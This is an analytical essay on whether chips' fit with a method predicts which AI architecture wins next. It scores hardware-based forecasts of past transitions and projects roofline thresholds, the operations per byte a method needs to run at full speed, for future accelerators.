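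He correctly predicted that learning would replace hand-coding, as Sutton's account would also suggest, but he did not say which method would win. He observed that the best programs at 1 MIPS were finely hand-crafted, while those at 100 MIPS had too many adjustable numbers for programmers to set, and learning did better. For example, programs that read printed text used hand-built detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s, and trainable programs appeared as computers passed 100 MIPS. But his examples of learning included the statistical tables of a speech recogniser, and a reader in 1998 would have had no reason to pick neural networks.

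He wrongly assumed that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate a person when people were so cheap, and that AI would therefore have to wait for affordable machines. Companies have since spent far more than that on single training runs. His own history of AI should have made him cautious. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. Spending less on each machine had offset thirty years of hardware gains, so spending more could also make the computing power available to AI grow faster than the hardware trend.

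Moravec also believed that memory would keep pace with speed, at about one megabyte per MIPS. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of memory. By his rule, it should have about 989 terabytes, over 12,000 times as much. He knew of exceptions, such as video processors, which had many MIPS for each megabyte, and graphics chips turned out to be another.

### A test on three transitions

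Suppose a forecaster predicts the next dominant method from hardware fit alone. They know the chips on sale, the published speed-ups and the existing methods, and they pick the method that would make the best use of the coming chips. The table shows how they would have scored five years and one year before each of three changes of dominant method. They get the class right if their pick computes in broadly the same way as the winner, and the date right if they had grounds to expect the change within about two years.

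| Change | Forecast made in | What fit favoured | Class | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 2012 | 2007 | Methods with dense arithmetic | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| | 2011 | Large neural networks of several kinds | Right | Partly right | Right |
| Transformers, 2017 | 2012 | Networks that process all words at once | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| | 2016 | Convolutional networks for text | Right | Wrong | Right |
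| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2019 | Larger parallel training runs | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| | 2023 | Larger parallel training runs | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

In 2007 graphics cards were improving faster than CPUs, and early experiments favoured neural networks over methods that depend on irregular memory access. But the speed-ups in training were still small, and nobody knew how much computation it would take to recognise photographs, so there was no basis for predicting when neural networks would become dominant.

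By 2011 the speed-ups had reached 40-fold or more, which justified expecting a change soon. But they gave no particular reason to expect convolutional networks, because the largest published speed-up was for a fully connected layer. The reason to prefer convolution was its lower error rate on images, which hardware speed-ups don't measure.

In 2012 a forecaster could see that GPUs suited parallel work and that recurrent networks were serial, but could not have named the transformer, because researchers did not use attention for translation until 2014. Over the next few years translation moved towards LSTMs, which are recurrent. LSTMs suited GPUs better than the statistical systems they replaced, which looked up phrases in large tables, but less well than the parallel networks the forecaster had in mind. By 2016 LSTMs had proved hard to spread over several chips and a convolutional system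 was almost as accurate, so a forecaster would naturally have expected convolution to win within a year or two. Convolution did take the lead, but the transformer overtook it about a month later.

Reasoning models are the most damaging case for forecasts based on hardware fit. In both 2019 and 2023, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth favoured large parallel training runs over long generation. A fit-based forecast would have named bigger pretraining runs as the driver of progress, which was a good guess up to 2023. The next driver seems to have been reasoning, which uses chips badly because it requires long generation. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of model capabilities began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly the time when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. Raschka,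 in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, singles out DeepSeek's paper of January 2025, which showed that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning-like behaviour. The timing doesn't prove that reasoning caused the acceleration, which began some months before OpenAI released o1.

This last score depends on whether the forecaster had to name the next driver or the next paradigm. A forecaster asked for the next paradigm in 2019 could have said "still transformers" and been right.

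### How little three cases can show

The class was right for two of the three changes. Tossing a coin would do at least that well half the time. From this record, someone with no prior opinion about fit should conclude that its true success rate is between about 25% and 90%. The table's six rows are not six independent tests, because the two forecasts for each change rest on much the same facts.

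Hindsight also makes the scores look better than they are. "Networks that process all words at once" is a convenient class because we know that the transformer belongs to it. A forecaster in 2012 might equally have chosen "networks with convolutional layers", which had just won in vision, and been wrong about translation.

The test also covers only years in which the leading method changed. A forecaster who predicted every January that the current leader would stay in front would fail all three cases in the table, but would have been right in 12 of the 15 years from 2012 to 2026. A forecaster who relied on hardware fit would have predicted every January from 2013 to 2016 that parallel networks would take over language, and would have been wrong all four times before being right in 2017. To be useful, a hardware forecast has to be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes, and checking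 this requires counting false alarms.

### Well-suited methods that did not win

Several losing methods fitted the chips at least as well as the eventual winners. Large fully connected networks trained one layer at a time had the best speed-ups of 2009, and convolutional translation models were as parallel as transformers. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) reviews later examples.

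The Linformer compresses the keys and values of a text into a fixed number of rows. Its computation grows in proportion to the text's length and still consists of dense matrix products. But it doesn't work for models that generate text one token at a time, the kind most developers wanted. Fichtl and colleagues conclude that early designs of this kind are generally no longer competitive.

Another is the Retentive Network, or RetNet, from 2023. It has a parallel form for training and an equivalent step-by-step form for generating text, in which each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text is. In theory, it suits the hardware better than a transformer in both stages. However, its memory fades at rates that don't depend on the text, and later designs let the input control the fading.

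Convolutional image networks and transformers both fit the hardware well and won. Counting the four losers just described, only two of six methods with good fit succeeded, and a more thorough search would certainly find more losers. Despite poor fit, LSTMs led translation for about three years and reasoning models drove progress. Good fit seems to help a method remain competitive, especially if it makes training parallel, but it is a poor guide to which of the competitive methods will win.

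Fast methods can have mathematical weaknesses that a comparison of speeds would not reveal. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) considers tasks such as finding the two most similar documents in a collection, where 10,000 documents make about 50 million pairs. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no method whose computation grows much more slowly than the square of the number of documents can always get the answer right. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can do so. Like the theorems on tracking objects, this result concerns the worst case and collections of any size, so a faster method may still do well on ordinary texts.

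### Projecting arithmetic and bandwidth

A forecaster can still ask which methods future chips will favour. The roofline threshold is the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of memory traffic) that a method needs to run at full speed. If peak arithmetic speed grows by a factor of a every two years and memory bandwidth by a factor of b, this threshold grows by a factor of (a/b)³ in six years.

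*AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over two decades, arithmetic throughput grew an average of 3.0-fold every two years and memory bandwidth 1.6-fold. At those rates, the threshold would rise (3.0/1.6)³ = 6.6-fold in six years, from the H100's 295 operations per byte in 2022 to about 1,945 in 2028.

Other measurements give very different answers. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) covers only machine learning chips, and Epoch AI found in *Trends in machine learning hardware* that these chips' memory bandwidth doubled every four years, with a range of three to five. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) cites yearly growth of 60% for computing power and 7% for memory since the 1980s. A fourth estimate assumes that the growth rate over the five years between the V100 and the H100 holds for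 six years.

| Source of the growth rates | Arithmetic, six years | Bandwidth, six years | Rise in threshold | Threshold in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking the Memory Wall* | 16.8× | 1.5× | 11.2× | 3,300 |
| *AI and Memory Wall* | 27× | 4.1× | 6.6× | 1,945 |
| V100 to H100 | 12× | 4.8× | 2.5× | 730 |
| Rahman and Epoch AI | 6.1× | 2.8× | 2.2× | 640 |

The top row is the least relevant because the 7% figure probably describes memory latency, not bandwidth. The bottom row covers the relevant chips, accelerators, and gives a range of 450 to 780 if bandwidth doubles every three to five years. A rough doubling of the threshold is therefore a better starting point for them than a 6.6-fold rise.

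Even that gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth comes mostly from circuits for matrix products. Epoch AI puts growth in raw operations per second at about 20% a year, with further gains from Tensor Cores and shorter number formats. At 20% a year, speed triples in six years, almost matching the growth in bandwidth. For a method that can't use Tensor Cores, the balance between arithmetic and memory would hardly change, but the method would fall steadily behind those that can.

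Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the arithmetic speed, so the threshold in operations per byte also doubles. But each byte now holds twice as many weights, so the number of tokens that must share each weight stays the same. A forecaster who looked only at operations per byte would see the threshold double, even though the required batch size had not changed.

### Which methods the projection disfavours

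The next table applies the roofline rule to five calculations, using the H100's threshold and two of the projected thresholds. It shows the share of peak speed each calculation could reach without changes to its program.

| Calculation | Operations per byte | Threshold 295 | Threshold 640 | Threshold 1,945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text for one user | 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Attention without FlashAttention | 64 | 22% | 10% | 3% |
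| MiniMax's sparse attention | 85 | 29% | 13% | 4% |
| Layer with 1,024 inputs, batch of 512 | 315 | 100% | 49% | 16% |
| Product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 2,730 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of these calculations would get slower. At the Epoch AI rates, text for one user would appear 2.8 times as fast in 2028 as in 2022, while the large matrix product would run 6.1 times as fast. This puts methods that need many different weights for few tokens at a disadvantage. To run at full speed, a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 would need batches of 20,500 tokens instead of about 9,500, or 62,000 at the highest threshold in the table. An ordinary recurrent network would need to train on 640 texts in parallel instead of about 300, or 1,945 at the highest threshold.

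Bandwidth between chips grew even more slowly, 1.4-fold every two years according to *AI and Memory Wall*. At those rates, the arithmetic chips can do for each byte they send rises almost tenfold in six years. That is another problem for mixture-of-experts models, which depend heavily on communication between chips.

The trend would help methods that do more arithmetic each time they read the weights. A diffusion language model that writes a block of 256 tokens together and refines it over 32 rounds does 32 times as much arithmetic as a model that writes the tokens one by one, but it reads the weights 32 times instead of 256. On an H100 serving one user, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic for both models, so the diffusion model would finish the block about eight times as fast. With many users at once, this advantage shrinks or disappears because the token-by-token model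 can use each read of the weights for several users. The proof by Liu and colleagues suggests that diffusion may also lack the serial computation that makes written steps useful. A forecaster using hardware trends would consider diffusion models candidates, but not favourites.

### What a different memory would change

Chip makers can already change the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth. The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 but a higher bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second, which lowers the threshold from 295 to 206. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from an investment firm, reports up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Bandwidth rose only 1.4-fold, so at least part of the rest of the gain probably comes from the H200's larger memory, which lets it serve more users at once.

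More recent figures support this. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of headlines, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. These are totals for all chips, so they can't replace the projection's per-chip growth rates, but they suggest that the chips companies now buy are better suited to running models.

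Memory may not stay this easy to add. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts memory at nearly two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components in May 2026. Epoch AI also found that AI chips used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory produced in 2025, and that prices jumped in early 2026.

A larger change would need a new design. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) calls for stacking memory and arithmetic circuits in three dimensions, and lists high-bandwidth flash among the emerging options. If stacking increased a chip's memory bandwidth tenfold, its threshold would fall from 640 to 64, and attention could run at full speed without FlashAttention. A mixture-of-experts model would need batches of about 2,000 tokens. A graph network that does one operation per byte would run ten times as fast but still reach only 1.6% of peak. Recurrent networks could train on 64 texts at a time, but they would still have to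 process each text in order.

Cheap, fast flash memory would favour models with very many weights and few active at a time. Flash stores far more data for the money but wears out when a program writes to it often, so it suits weights, which stay fixed while a model is in use, better than a cache that grows with every token.

### Why such forecasts fail

A forecast can fail because the hardware trend breaks. Moravec assumed the ratio of memory to speed would stay constant, but accelerators departed from it by four orders of magnitude. The H200 lowered a threshold that would have risen by almost 90% every two years at long-run average rates. Forecasters can partly guard against such breaks by using a range of growth rates and asking who would gain from breaking the trend. When memory makes up most of a chip's component cost, for example, its buyers evidently value memory highly.

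In other cases the hardware develops as expected, but researchers redesign a method to suit it. DeltaNet, published in 2021, corrects its memory after every token, and the obvious way to train it processes one token at a time. In 2024 another team rewrote the calculation to run in parallel across the text, and versions of DeltaNet now make up most of the layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. Anyone who dismissed DeltaNet in 2021 for its poor hardware fit was right about the implementation but missed that the method could be reworked. Mamba-2 is a similar case. It would have been safer to predict that successful layers would consist mostly of large matrix products, without predicting which existing method they would come from.

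Forecasting from hardware would have missed reasoning models even though both the chips and the architecture were as expected. The leading models in 2024 were still transformers on GPUs, but the forecaster would have wrongly assumed that whatever used the chips best would contribute most to progress. The forecaster needed evidence about what long chains of reasoning could add, and experiments from 2021 and 2022 had already provided some. Better growth rates or a wider list of architectures would not have corrected the mistake. One trader on Manifold gave up a "No" position in Rush's market for a related reason, expecting researchers to work on reinforcement learning and mostly abandon the search for new architectures.

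A new kind of demand can also change the hardware trend. Models that write long answers made memory bandwidth more valuable, which probably explains some of the recent shift towards chips that are better at running models. A projection made in 2023 from past growth in arithmetic speed and bandwidth would have missed this shift, because those growth rates came from a period when training mattered more.
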